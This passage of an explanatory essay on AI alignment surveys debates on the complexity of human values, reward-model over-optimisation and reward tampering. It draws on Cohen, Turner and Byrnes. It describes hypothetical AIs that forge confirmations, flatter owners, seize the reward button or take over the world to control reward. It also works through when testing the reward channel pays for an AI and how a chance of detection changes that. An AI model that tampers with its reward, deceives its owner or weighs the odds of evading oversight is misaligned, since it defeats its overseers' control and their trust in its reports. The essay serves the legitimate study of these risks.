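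Barnett separates knowing from specifying because an AI that merely knows might lie or say nothing. The difference is real, but asking a language model for its verdict only partly avoids this problem, because whether the model reliably reports what it has worked out depends on its goals. This is a small worry if the model rates itineraries, but it would be a serious one if the model assessed plans that no human could check. Anybody who relied on that model would be assuming part of the alignment they set out to achieve.

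Some participants doubted that anyone could separate specifying a goal from pursuing it in current systems. One asked how critics knew that GPT-4 only "predicts" human preferences and does not have them, and what evidence about its inner workings could support that claim. A commenter called Max H replied that a system would probably need roughly human-level ability, including the ability to act on its own, before he would say it had preferences in a meaningful sense. Vojta Kovarik was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He wrote that the problem was always to make *powerful* AIs care *robustly*, so that they have no competing aims, behave correctly in new situations, and don't break down under much stronger optimisation pressure. Kovarik's version is the most useful of these because it doesn't require a theory of machine motivation, and because he says he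 would be more optimistic if developers could make a model that nobody could talk out of its rules, without relying on extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

### What remains of the argument from complexity

In a summary that Barnett accepted, one commenter said that the values an AI needs were supposed to be a small target that nobody would hit by chance, but that a very short instruction now points to roughly human values, namely "call GPT and ask it what is good". An objector pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short. Others replied that a stranger lacks the context and thinks too slowly, whereas a language model built into the AI would have all of the AI's knowledge. The model would be a better adviser, but the objection still has force because neither the quality of the adviser nor the shortness of the instruction determines whether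 the AI acts on the advice.

One commenter made a more careful attempt to explain what complexity contributes. The argument is that people fail when they try to write down what they want, so what they want is algorithmically complex. An AI will get its values from some process, which makes some values more likely than others. Nobody knows how to steer that process to a specific target, and an unsteered process favours simple values, so an AI is unlikely to end up with human values. The commenter noted that Barnett was attacking a different argument, which, unlike this one, assumes that complex values are harder to point at.

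Another commenter objected that the argument barely uses complexity either. If a set of values takes $N$ bits to state, an unsteered process that favours simplicity produces those values with a probability of about $2^{-N}$. Suppose the goal of having as much diamond as possible takes 100 bits and human values take 8,000. The chance of getting the diamond goal is then $2^{-100}$, or about one in a million trillion trillion. The chance of getting human values is far smaller, but the difference hardly matters, because even very simple chosen values would almost certainly not appear without control over training.

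Complexity matters if the builders have partial control, a case that the same commenter raised. Suppose they can fix $k$ bits of the result and chance decides the rest. The probability of success is about $2^{-(N-k)}$ when $N$ is greater than $k$, and close to 1 otherwise. With 200 bits of control, the builders could make the diamond maximiser but would have almost no chance of getting human values. Barnett's function would be extremely valuable in that case, because a reference to it might need only 50 bits. The commenter doubted that the real world is like this. Developers have no trouble getting machines to compute very complex functions, including passable judgements of value. The difficulty, if there is any, is in getting such a function to serve as the AI's values. The writer who proposed the original steps agreed that this is the problem.

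A story about cells in the same discussion also gives a reason to question the assumption that a reference needs only 50 bits. Alice wants to grow meat from bovine stem cells, which would take about 500 particular changes to the genome. In her world it costs a billion dollars to read one genome, so she can only grow large batches and keep the cells that produce the best meat. That improves the meat a little but also selects for cancer-like growths. Bob tells her that researchers have published a program that scores any genome for suitability, so her target is now simple because she can define it as whatever the program rates highly. Alice agrees that the target is now short for anyone writing computer programs, but her cells can't run the program, and she still has no way to make the 500 changes in them.

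Alice is right that a short description helps only if the process that builds the thing can use it. Having a judge model on a server does not by itself make "what the judge approves of" a likely goal for a network in training. Another commenter thought the story was out of date, since it fits a world where nobody has any idea how to direct an AI using concepts it has already learned, and several proposals for doing that now exist. Training does give developers far more influence over a network than Alice has over her cells. But Bob's program examines the genome, which is what Alice wants to change, while a judge model examines the assistant's letters and bookings, not its goals. Training on a judge's scores is therefore more like Alice's batches of meat than like editing a genome. It improves what the test measures and may also favour traits that the test doesn't detect.

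So the complexity of human values does not by itself show that alignment is hard. The argument from lack of control still holds, and it would apply almost as well to a simple goal. There is also reason to doubt that values deserve a special place in the argument. One participant observed that if the danger comes from teaching an AI something very complex, what matters is the most complex thing people want from it, which might be the ability to invent molecular machinery.

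### Three ways to connect the function

In the 2017 talk, Soares said that the critical work was designing a good process for learning values and connecting the part of the AI that maximises to the function this process produces. "Connecting" the AI to this scoring function, $f$, could mean at least three things.

Developers today mostly use $f$ as the reward in training, to raise $\mathbb{E}[f(y)]$, the expected score of a piece of work $y$. The function stays outside the network, and the developers can delete it when training ends, leaving a network whose past work scored well. For this to succeed, $f$ must stay accurate on whatever the network learns to produce, and the behaviour that earned high scores must carry over to situations that $f$ never scored. A better $f$ helps with the first requirement but much less with the second, because two networks with different goals can earn identical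 scores throughout training.

The AI can also use the function to choose actions while it runs. The assistant might choose the action $a$ with the highest $\mathbb{E}[f(o) \mid a]$, where $o$ is what it will observe afterwards, such as confirmation pages and messages from the owner. The programmers then write the objective into the system directly instead of relying on training to produce it. But $f$ receives only observations, so a forged confirmation page scores as well as a real one, and the assistant may find it easier to forge one than to book the flight. This design is safe only if the AI can't change its observations without making what they report true, and the cleaning robot that covers a mess violates that condition.

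A planner can apply $f$ to outcomes instead. It uses a model of the world to predict the outcome $s$ of each plan $a$ and picks the plan with the highest $\mathbb{E}[f(s) \mid a]$. If the assistant considers forging the page, it predicts an owner stranded at the airport, and $f$ gives that outcome a low score. Some researchers propose such planners as a safety design for this reason. The planner's model has to represent what will happen, not only what the AI will see, in a form that $f$ can take as input. If $f$ is a language-model judge, that input is text, so another component has to describe the predicted outcome in words, and whatever the description omits cannot affect the score. Errors in $f$ also matter more here, because a planner that compares millions of plans tends to choose one that $f$ overrates. It also tends to choose plans whose consequences it has predicted too optimistically.

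Barnett and Yudkowsky seem to disagree partly because they have in mind different ways of connecting the function to the AI. Barnett describes engineers connecting a function that scores states of the world to a "generic function maximizer", which is a planner. Yudkowsky's reply concerns an AI that learns from a signal and investigates what controls that signal. Barnett's evidence, the good behaviour of GPT-4, comes from a language model, and developers do not build language models with a separate component that predicts outcomes and a place to attach a function that scores them. Even if $f$ were good enough for a planner, using it as a reward might not produce an AI that pursues what $f$ measures.

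### Whether such a function exists yet

In one sense, a function that scores outcomes already exists, since AI graders supply rewards in training. Stephen McAleese writes in a comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that a reward model starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, so it should contain everything that model knows about people.

It is less clear that these graders are the function Barnett described, because he wanted one that was transparent and legible. A critic replied that a function made of hundreds of gigabytes of numbers hardly qualifies, even if it always gives the same output for the same input. The critic added that if every call to the model were replaced with a question to real people, little would be lost except speed and low cost. Barnett can answer that he only needs the verdicts to be visible, which they are. But then the case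 for the function depends entirely on whether the verdicts are good enough for a particular use.

Soares argued in his own comments that the hard part had always been to identify things that remain good when something optimises for them very strongly, not to work out that you should phone for help when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could nearly identify such things to whatever extent ordinary humans can. Soares answered that ordinary humans can't do it, at least not directly and not in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimiser. He allowed that careful people could do it indirectly, with an instruction that refers to what they would conclude after reflection. But he objected to substituting a language model's picture of people for the people themselves, because small flaws in how it models their reflection could lead to large differences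 in the result.

Barnett considers this standard unreasonable and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, which is about the judgements "you would make" rather than those of an ideal moralist. That seems a fair reading of the essay. A judge as reliable as a human is enough for a person who wants to know whether one finished itinerary is any good. But an optimiser searches for the outputs that the judge scores highest, and the judge's errors on those outputs are not representative of its errors in general. A judge that is right about 99 in 100 ordinary itineraries may be wrong about nearly all the ones that an optimiser selects.

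### What happens when training pushes on a reward model

Researchers call this effect over-optimisation. Suppose, as a simple example, that a reward model's score is an itinerary's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. An itinerary that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average. Selecting for high scores still improves quality in this case, but by half as much as the scores suggest. If very large errors are much more common than very high quality, extreme scores come almost entirely from error, and the expected gain from selecting for them shrinks towards zero. The expected gain can become negative if whatever fools the reward model also displaces something useful, as when confident padding replaces the departure times in an itinerary.

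Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its ratings, optimised a language model against a proxy, and then scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as:

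$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the trained and the initial model give to an output $y$, and the average runs over outputs of the trained model. A model that has not changed has a divergence of 0. Choosing the best of 16 drafts amounts to a divergence of about 1.8, and to reach 20 in this way one would have to choose from more than a billion drafts. For reinforcement learning, with $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the change in the gold score closely followed

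$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and on how much data it learned from. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the early gains arrive and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors eat into them. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, values chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these results:

| KL divergence | $d$ | Change in gold score |
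|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 144 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

The model's performance by the gold standard peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Beyond that point, more training makes the model worse, and by the last row it is worse than before training. A developer who saw only the proxy's score would have no warning, because that score can keep rising. The peak's position is very sensitive to the proxy's quality. If $\beta$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from a divergence of 20 to about 106, and its height rises from 1.79 to 3.09.

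A common precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the model diverges from its starting point. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. It seems to have helped no more than stopping the training early would have. Larger language models performed better overall and gained less from the training than smaller ones, but they over-optimised to a very similar extent.

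Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. The formula used for separate reward models also described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human ones, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. Models trained this way can learn that longer answers tend to win, and smaller models relied more on such simple features. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence from the original model, but it did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

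A result from September 2026 is more encouraging in one respect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built from models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and asks how the size of the training set and the amount of optimisation work together. Performance rises roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and $K$ is the divergence that the developers allow. The fit is very close, and it holds across model sizes, levels of noise and two methods of optimisation. While $K$ is the smaller quantity, more optimisation helps. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, up to a constant, the formula levels off, whereas the curve from 2022 turns down. One possible reason is that $K$ is a limit, and a well-designed method does not have to use all of it. If so, an imperfect judge need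 not ruin the result, provided that somebody restrains the optimiser.

Doubling the highest performance that the data will support requires $\log M$ to become four times as large, which means raising $M$ to the fourth power. A developer with 10,000 comparisons would need 10,000 trillion comparisons. Collecting more data of the same kind is therefore a very slow way to make a judge safe to optimise against, and most of the improvement would have to come from stronger judges or better kinds of feedback. The gold standard was itself an AI, which may share the proxies' errors.

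Experiments with AI graders by Plesner and colleagues suggest that ordinary accuracy tests are a poor guide to how well a judge's scores hold up when another system is optimised to raise them. Barnett's bet concerned whether AI systems would match people at telling good outcomes from bad ones. A system could do this well enough for Barnett to win and still produce scores that are a poor target to maximise. The only direct way to find out is to optimise against those scores and have someone else judge the results.

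## What a button press tells the AI

Even a scoring function that made no errors, and so gave its highest scores to the best outcomes, would still have to send those scores to the AI through some piece of equipment. Yudkowsky made this point to Barnett in 2024, using the example of a person who rewards the AI by pressing a button. He wrote that an AI that experiments to find out what "really" controls the button will find that drugging the person works, and so does building a robot to seize the button. In his view, the AI would then conclude that these methods were what the reward had meant all along.

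### From a finished job to a stored number

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) imagines an AI whose permanent goal is a "reward button" that users press when the AI pleases them. The AI might go on to fill the solar system with ever larger numbers that record its total reward. Yudkowsky also describes an AI that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces, a version of his objection to Hibbard. That AI has a poor definition of a smile, and a better one might help, but the AI with the button may understand perfectly well what pleases its users. It has found a more direct way to get the same reward.

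Amodei and colleagues point out that the mathematics of reinforcement learning treats reward as something the environment supplies, but in a real machine some piece of hardware, perhaps a sensor, has to work out even the score of a board game. An agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with that hardware. Nobody can therefore build a perfectly faithful version of an abstract objective, because some sequences of actions physically replace it. They found this most worrying when a person is part of the reward channel, since the agent may then gain by coercing or harming that person. In theory, reward could instead be calculated from everything the agent has ever done and observed, which would make it possible to withhold reward from a robot that had covered its own camera. But such a function would often be too complicated to use, and it would also have to run on a computer that the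 agent could tamper with.

In the assistant's case, the path to a reward has six steps: the job goes well, the owner sees this, the owner approves, the owner presses the button, a current runs along the wire, and the computer stores a 1. An automatic grader has a shorter path, perhaps a program that runs tests, a file of results and a stored number, but an agent could interfere with it too.

If the owner is attentive and nobody interferes, all six events happen together or not at all. After 10,000 jobs, the assistant could explain its rewards equally well by good work, the owner's approval or current in the wire. More jobs of the same kind would not help it choose between these explanations. It could tell them apart only if interference made a later event happen without the earlier ones.

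| What the assistant does | What it can rule out if a reward still arrives |
|---|---|
| Forges a confirmation for a flight it never booked | That reward depends on the job |
| Flatters the owner into approving a visibly poor booking | That reward depends on the job, or on the owner seeing a good one |
| Presses the button with a robot arm | That reward depends on the job or the owner |
| Sends a current along the wire | That reward depends on the job, the owner or the button |
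| Writes a 1 into memory | That reward depends on anything except the stored number |

In each case the reward still arrives, because the later links work as before. In Yudkowsky's 2004 example the AI settles on the stored number, and in his 2024 example it settles on the button or the person who presses it. The difference matters little to the argument, because none of these is the finished job.

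### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) builds on this observation to argue how a very capable agent would behave. The paper analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and finds that the agent can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to. When people send a large reward to show that something satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

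Their main example gives the designers everything Barnett asked for. A magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Cohen says he dislikes the common term "specification gaming" for what happens next because it suggests that the designers could have avoided the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. They could not have improved on a box that is always right.

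Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The intended hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the physical hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera records. (Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is.) The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward then equals the number on the paper, which refutes the intended hypothesis. From then on, a reward-maximising agent tries to control what the camera records.

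The agent may be unsure how this test will turn out, but the designers can know in advance because they built the reward channel to run through the camera. So the camera determines the reward every time, and the agent's initial opinion affects only whether it runs the test.

The agent could refute the hypothesis about the camera by unplugging the camera and feeding digits into the cable. But that would only move its belief one link closer to its own memory. No experiment can move the belief back towards the box, because every reward arrives through the last link.

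An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested that the designers hold up the sheet of paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen answered that the agent must receive "doesn't count" as a signal too, perhaps from a second button. The agent could then adopt a revised physical hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the second button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated, and Cohen allows that enough such complications might stop the agent from considering physical hypotheses at all. He would like researchers to find out whether this approach is reasonable.

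### Six assumptions

Cohen numbers the assumptions behind the argument in the interview. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when information is worth its cost.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the intended hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
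5. It has a rich enough choice of actions that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward, which for Cohen probably means taking over the world.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions produce an agent that believes the physical hypothesis. The last two allow it to act on that belief when people resist. In an article on The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concede that this may begin to feel like a lot of assumptions, and ask readers to notice how plausible each one is. But a conclusion that depends on six plausible assumptions can still be doubtful. If the assumptions were independent and each had a probability of 0.9, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. They are surely not independent, since the same general ability would help an agent form hypotheses, plan tests and win contests, so the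 true figure might be a good deal higher. The absence of a strong bias depends less obviously on ability, and that assumption deserves the closest look.

Cohen defends the first assumption by arguing that an AI must meet it to do useful work. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the early rounds of each game to guess what earns points, and then check its guess. The assistant is in a similar position whenever its owner gives it a new kind of errand. Cohen accepts that a system for one narrow task might do well without this kind of reasoning. Guessing which objects in a game are worth points is also arguably very different from asking how the console's hardware works.

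AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner described in *Embedded Agency*, satisfies the second assumption in theory. It receives an observation and a reward at every step, assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, and chooses actions with high expected reward. Because it also takes later rewards into account, it may explore to gain information. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what reinforcement learning would look like with unlimited computation. Cohen expects ordinary progress in the field to produce rational exploration unless designers deliberately avoid it. He doesn't treat it as inevitable, since he has designed an agent that lacks it.

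The fifth and sixth assumptions limit the argument more than its conclusion might suggest. An agent that tampers visibly but can't stop people from switching it off will usually lose reward by tampering. For this reason, Cohen said on Hear This Idea that he doubts the argument applies to moderately advanced agents. He thinks the necessary level is almost certainly within practical reach, but finds it plausible that reaching it could take another 80 years.

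### What one test is worth

A calculation shows why an agent might run the test even if it thinks the intended hypothesis is probably right. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.9 to "reward follows the job" and 0.1 to "reward follows the button", and has 1,000 steps left. Honest work earns an average of 0.8 a step under both hypotheses, since some jobs fail. Holding the button down earns 1 a step if reward follows the button, and 0 if it follows the job.

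Honest work can't change these probabilities. By Bayes' rule, after some experience $D$,

$$\frac{P(\text{button}\mid D)}{P(\text{job}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{button})}{P(D\mid \text{job})}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}$$

Both hypotheses predict the results of honest work equally well, so the middle fraction is 1 however long the assistant works. Holding the button for a single step shows which hypothesis is true, because the reward is then certain under one and impossible under the other.

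The assistant has three options. If it works honestly throughout, it expects 1,000 × 0.8 = 800. If it holds the button throughout without a test, it expects only 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If it holds the button for one step and then does whatever the result favours, it earns 1,000 if reward follows the button. If reward follows the job, it earns nothing on the first step and 0.8 on each of the other 999, a total of 799.2. The expected reward is

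$$0.1 \times 1{,}000 + 0.9 \times 799.2 \approx 819$$

So the test raises expected reward by about 19. It does so even though the assistant thinks that the test will probably fail, because failure costs less than one point of reward and success gains 200. With $N$ steps left and an average reward of $w$ for honest work, the test pays whenever the probability of the button hypothesis is above

$$p^* = \frac{w}{N(1-w)+w}$$

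| Steps left | Average reward for honest work | Probability above which the test pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.0004% |

In Cohen's example, an agent should not bother testing two hypotheses if it cares about only its next five rewards and thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other. The formula gives the same answer by a wide margin. It also implies that a long future can make testing worthwhile even when the less likely hypothesis is very improbable, and that an agent has less reason to test when honest work already earns nearly the maximum reward.

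The example makes the test unusually attractive. It allows only two hypotheses, which one step is enough to tell apart, and it assumes that the assistant can hold the button for all the remaining steps and that nobody punishes it for trying. If there were a chance of about 2.4% that the owner would notice the test and shut the assistant down for good after that step, whichever hypothesis is true, honest work would become the better choice. Watching the button therefore gives the owner some protection, at least while the assistant can't find a test that the owner would miss. The example also assumes that the assistant wants reward, which many critics deny of trained systems.

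### How much bias would prevent the test

The figures also show how strongly a learner would have to favour the intended hypothesis for the test to stop being worthwhile. With 1,000 steps left, it would have to consider that hypothesis more than 250 times as likely as the physical one. If the learner favours short hypotheses, each extra bit needed to state the physical hypothesis halves its prior probability relative to the intended one, so a factor of 250 takes about 8 extra bits. With a million steps left, it takes about 18, because each doubling of the horizon adds only one bit. Even a billion-to-one bias, which would fit Cohen's word "enormous", takes only 30 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text.

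The bias is far larger in chess. On Hear This Idea, Cohen compares the hypothesis "I get reward when I win at chess" with a rival hypothesis that the agent is on Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and delivers reward when it judges the game won. The rival has to describe a whole world, which the agent never needs in order to play. A rational chess program would never use a move to test the rival hypothesis, and it would be hard to say which pawn moves could test it.

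The assistant has no such protection. To do its job, it must already understand computers, accounts, messages and people, so a hypothesis about a button takes few extra bits to specify. Complexity of value matters here too, because the intended hypothesis has to identify good work. If the assistant had to build that concept from nothing, the definition might take thousands of bits, and the hypothesis about the button would be much shorter.

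But an assistant that predicts presses well must already have a detailed model of what its owner likes. It may then need only a short description to specify either "what the owner would think a good job" or "what closes the circuit", and it isn't obvious which description is shorter. Cohen himself says the assumption can hold for one agent and fail for another, depending on the setting and how people deliver the reward. It seems plausible that the bias would be too weak in a capable assistant, but the argument does not prove it.

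*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes the same difficulty with a glove. A programmer holds the glove in front of an AI's webcam and presses a button to label it a positive example. If the AI acquires a goal about images, it can satisfy that goal by displaying a picture of a glove on a realistic monitor in front of the webcam. The programmer therefore needs the AI to reason about the causes of the image and to have a goal about gloves. This is correct but incomplete, because an image or a button press has many causes. The owner's finger, the owner's approval and the finished job all help to cause the press, so an AI that reasons about causes must still identify the right one.

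### Reward as the goal and reward as evidence

The assistant in the calculation treats reward as its goal, as AIXI does. It values a button press however the press comes about, and it values a test because the test may show how to get more presses. A different kind of agent would treat each press as evidence about some other goal, much as a courier treats a phone call that gives her an address. This agent couldn't achieve its goal by pressing the button itself, just as the courier couldn't shorten her trip by faking a call with a nearer address.

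With the same numbers, suppose the second agent gives a probability of 0.9 to "the owner wants their affairs in order" and 0.1 to "the owner wants the button held down". Honest work is worth 0.8 a step in either case. Holding the button is worth 1 a step if the owner wants it held down, and 0 otherwise. If the agent presses the button itself, it learns nothing about what the owner wants, because the press would have happened either way. It would lose a step of work and its expected total would fall from 800 to 799.3, so it has no reason to run the test and goes on working.

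*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process uninfluenceable if, roughly, the agent's actions can reveal facts about its goal but can't create them. An agent cannot manipulate such a process, and learning the reward function resembles Bayesian updating. Other learning processes are less secure. The paper refers to an algorithm that must ask a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters the right one, which gives it an incentive to tell the user the password.

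Treating reward as evidence is not enough by itself, however. The agent that Cohen and colleagues analyse already learns about its goal from observations, but past rewards are also evidence that the goal is simply to have the reward sent. The agent in the second calculation avoids this problem because its designers told it accurately which presses carry information. If it counted every press as equally informative, whoever caused it, its own press would support the hypothesis about the button, and it would soon behave like the first agent. And if it had started with a probability above 0.8 that the owner wanted the button held down, it would have done so without any test.

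The signal also doesn't have to be called a "reward". Cohen describes a chatbot that learns what its user wants during a conversation and treats remarks such as "perfect, that's great" as signs of success. It needs signs like these to learn new tasks as they come up. But the remarks reach it through a microphone or keyboard, so an agent that seeks them may find a way to produce them without helping the user.

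### Knowing what the designers meant

An AI clever enough to test its own reward channel would probably also know what the button was for. But the hypotheses in the first calculation are about what causes the computer to store a 1, not about what the owner meant. The assistant can be certain both that the owner meant presses to stand for good work and that a press without any good work also stores a 1. Both beliefs are true, and a more intelligent assistant would be more certain of both.

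People are often in the same position. Salespeople on commission usually know that the firm pays commission so that they will serve customers well. Some still sell a pensioner an insurance policy they know is useless. Others would refuse, but not because they understand the commission scheme better.

The objection would hold for an AI that already wanted to do what its owner meant. Such an AI would understand its owner well enough to recognise that a forged press is worthless, and greater intelligence would make it a better assistant. But the objection then assumes that the AI already has the goal its owner was supposed to teach it with the button.

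When an interviewer on Hear This Idea asked why the designers couldn't tell the AI the goal in words, Cohen asked where the sentence would go in the program that selects actions. He had seen no convincing proposal for turning a sentence into a program that does what the sentence means, though he did not think it impossible. Today's assistants act on written instructions, which seems to be a partial answer, but they do so because training, some of it by reward, shaped their networks to respond to instructions. Whether a much more capable assistant would follow the instruction "do what I mean", even when it could take control of the button instead, depends on what goals its training gave it.

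## Whether training produces an AI that wants reward

Cohen and colleagues analyse an agent that tests its reward channel because it wants reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument that training need not produce such an agent. Turner, an AI safety researcher, was objecting to people who, like Sutton and Barto, treat it as true by definition that agents seek reward.

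### Reward as something that changes a network

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In his example, such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward. The assistant would show this preference if it chose a press for a journey it never booked over planning a journey well and getting no press. Ordinary training rarely offers that choice. Because the definition is about choices, an agent can meet it even if nothing in its network represents reward.

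The argument starts from what a reward does inside the training program. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms that Turner has in mind, the program changes the network after an action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A \mid S)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, $\alpha$ is a small step size and $R$ is the reward. The last factor is the direction of change that would make action $A$ more likely in situation $S$. A reward of 1 moves the network a step in that direction, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. The policy doesn't have to receive $R$ as an input or represent it internally. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

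Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot drops rubbish into a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the button is pressed, so the reward strengthens computations about them. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes to its network. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button. Its earlier rewards did not strengthen any computation about getting rewards, and pressing the button would make it care less about rubbish, which would be bad by its current goals.

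Turner concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". This still allows for a system that values reward a little, or as a means to something else. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world, such as REINFORCE and PPO. The essay therefore doesn't cover an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, as AIXI does. He had also said he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

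The argument shows that reward need not become the goal, but it is weaker as a prediction of what the goal will be. If a network sometimes computes what the grader would like, that computation also tends to precede reward, so the update strengthens it too. Turner used to answer that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it appeared early in training, when the system would not yet know what reward was. Similarly, people grow attached to their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system.

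He has since withdrawn that answer for language models, which learn about reward from text before any reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because of this and partly because the training text contains so much about clever AIs that pursue reward. He also thinks developers could easily produce it on purpose, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser on its own. A system would disprove this only if it chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and did so by acting on the reward signal itself. An AI that writes the expected test answers into its code would not count, because many different motives could explain why it found an unintended way to pass.

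Turner also criticises the popular strategy of writing down what people want very accurately, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises the later essay in which he argues that each step contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. On his account, a reward only has to shape the AI well, as a dog trainer's treats do, and doesn't have to describe a good world. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says he lost thousands of hours to the reward-maximising assumption, proving theorems about power-seeking.

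If trained systems don't adopt their reward function as a goal, the button is less of a concern. But a simple version of Barnett's proposal is also less likely to work, because the systems won't adopt an excellent reward function as a goal either.

### When an AI would come to want the button

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI systems that learn as a brain does, reaches a different conclusion about a different kind of system, the "brain-like AGI" he expects someone will eventually build. This artificial general intelligence would plan with a model of the world and choose between plans with a learned value function, which each reward would correct. Learning and acting are also less distinct in such a system. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training has stopped only chooses actions, while one that learns continually, as people do, also revises its motives as it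 acts.

Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) considers what would happen if programmers wired this AI's reward function to a physical button. He calls this a terrible plan, but thinks they could quite easily make the AI want the button pressed, much as a few doses of an addictive drug make a person want more.

He sets several conditions. The AI must experience some button presses, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them rather than hearing about them. It must be able to see each press, perhaps on a video feed, just before the reward arrives. Any other source of reward, such as a built-in curiosity drive, must be much weaker than the button, or the programmers must switch it off. The AI should already understand the world fairly well before the first press. People also need a record of pressing the button when they said they would, so that the AI trusts them.

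Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to need only a few presses of the reward button before it can plan how to get more, much as a person can plan a return to a restaurant after one delicious meal there. The person can work out how to make a reservation and which bus to take during roadworks. By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed millions of rewards to become good at Go.

Credit assignment explains why he chose a visible button. Suppose the assistant has done 100 jobs. To the owner, 80 good jobs looked good, five good jobs looked bad, ten bad jobs looked good, and five bad jobs looked bad. The owner pressed the button for every job that looked good, except for four good ones when the owner forgot.

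| What the assistant might come to value | Rewards when it happened | Rewards when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The owner presses the button | 86 of 86 | 0 of 14 |
| The job looks good to the owner | 86 of 90 | 0 of 10 |
| The job is good | 76 of 85 | 10 of 15 |

A value function that adds up a weight for each of these features would fit all 100 jobs exactly if it gave the press a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0. The press also comes a moment before the reward, while the good work may have ended the day before. A press looks much the same every time, whereas "being helpful" may mean booking a flight one day and advising against one the next. Byrnes therefore describes the button as inner alignment in "easy mode", and expects abstract goals to be far harder to instil.

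The programmers could hide the button. In another design that Byrnes describes, they pause the AI when it sends an email, read the email, assign a score and restart the AI with the reward. The AI doesn't notice a button press, so the reward attaches to sending a good email, which comes to feel satisfying in itself. This is close to Turner's robot. But without the first row of the table, the best predictor of reward is whether the job *looks* good. Byrnes expects a capable AI to learn this difference, so that it values seeming to complete the task and dislikes getting caught. A commenter compares this with punishing students who cheat, which may convince some that cheating is wrong but may lead others to wait until the teacher leaves the room.

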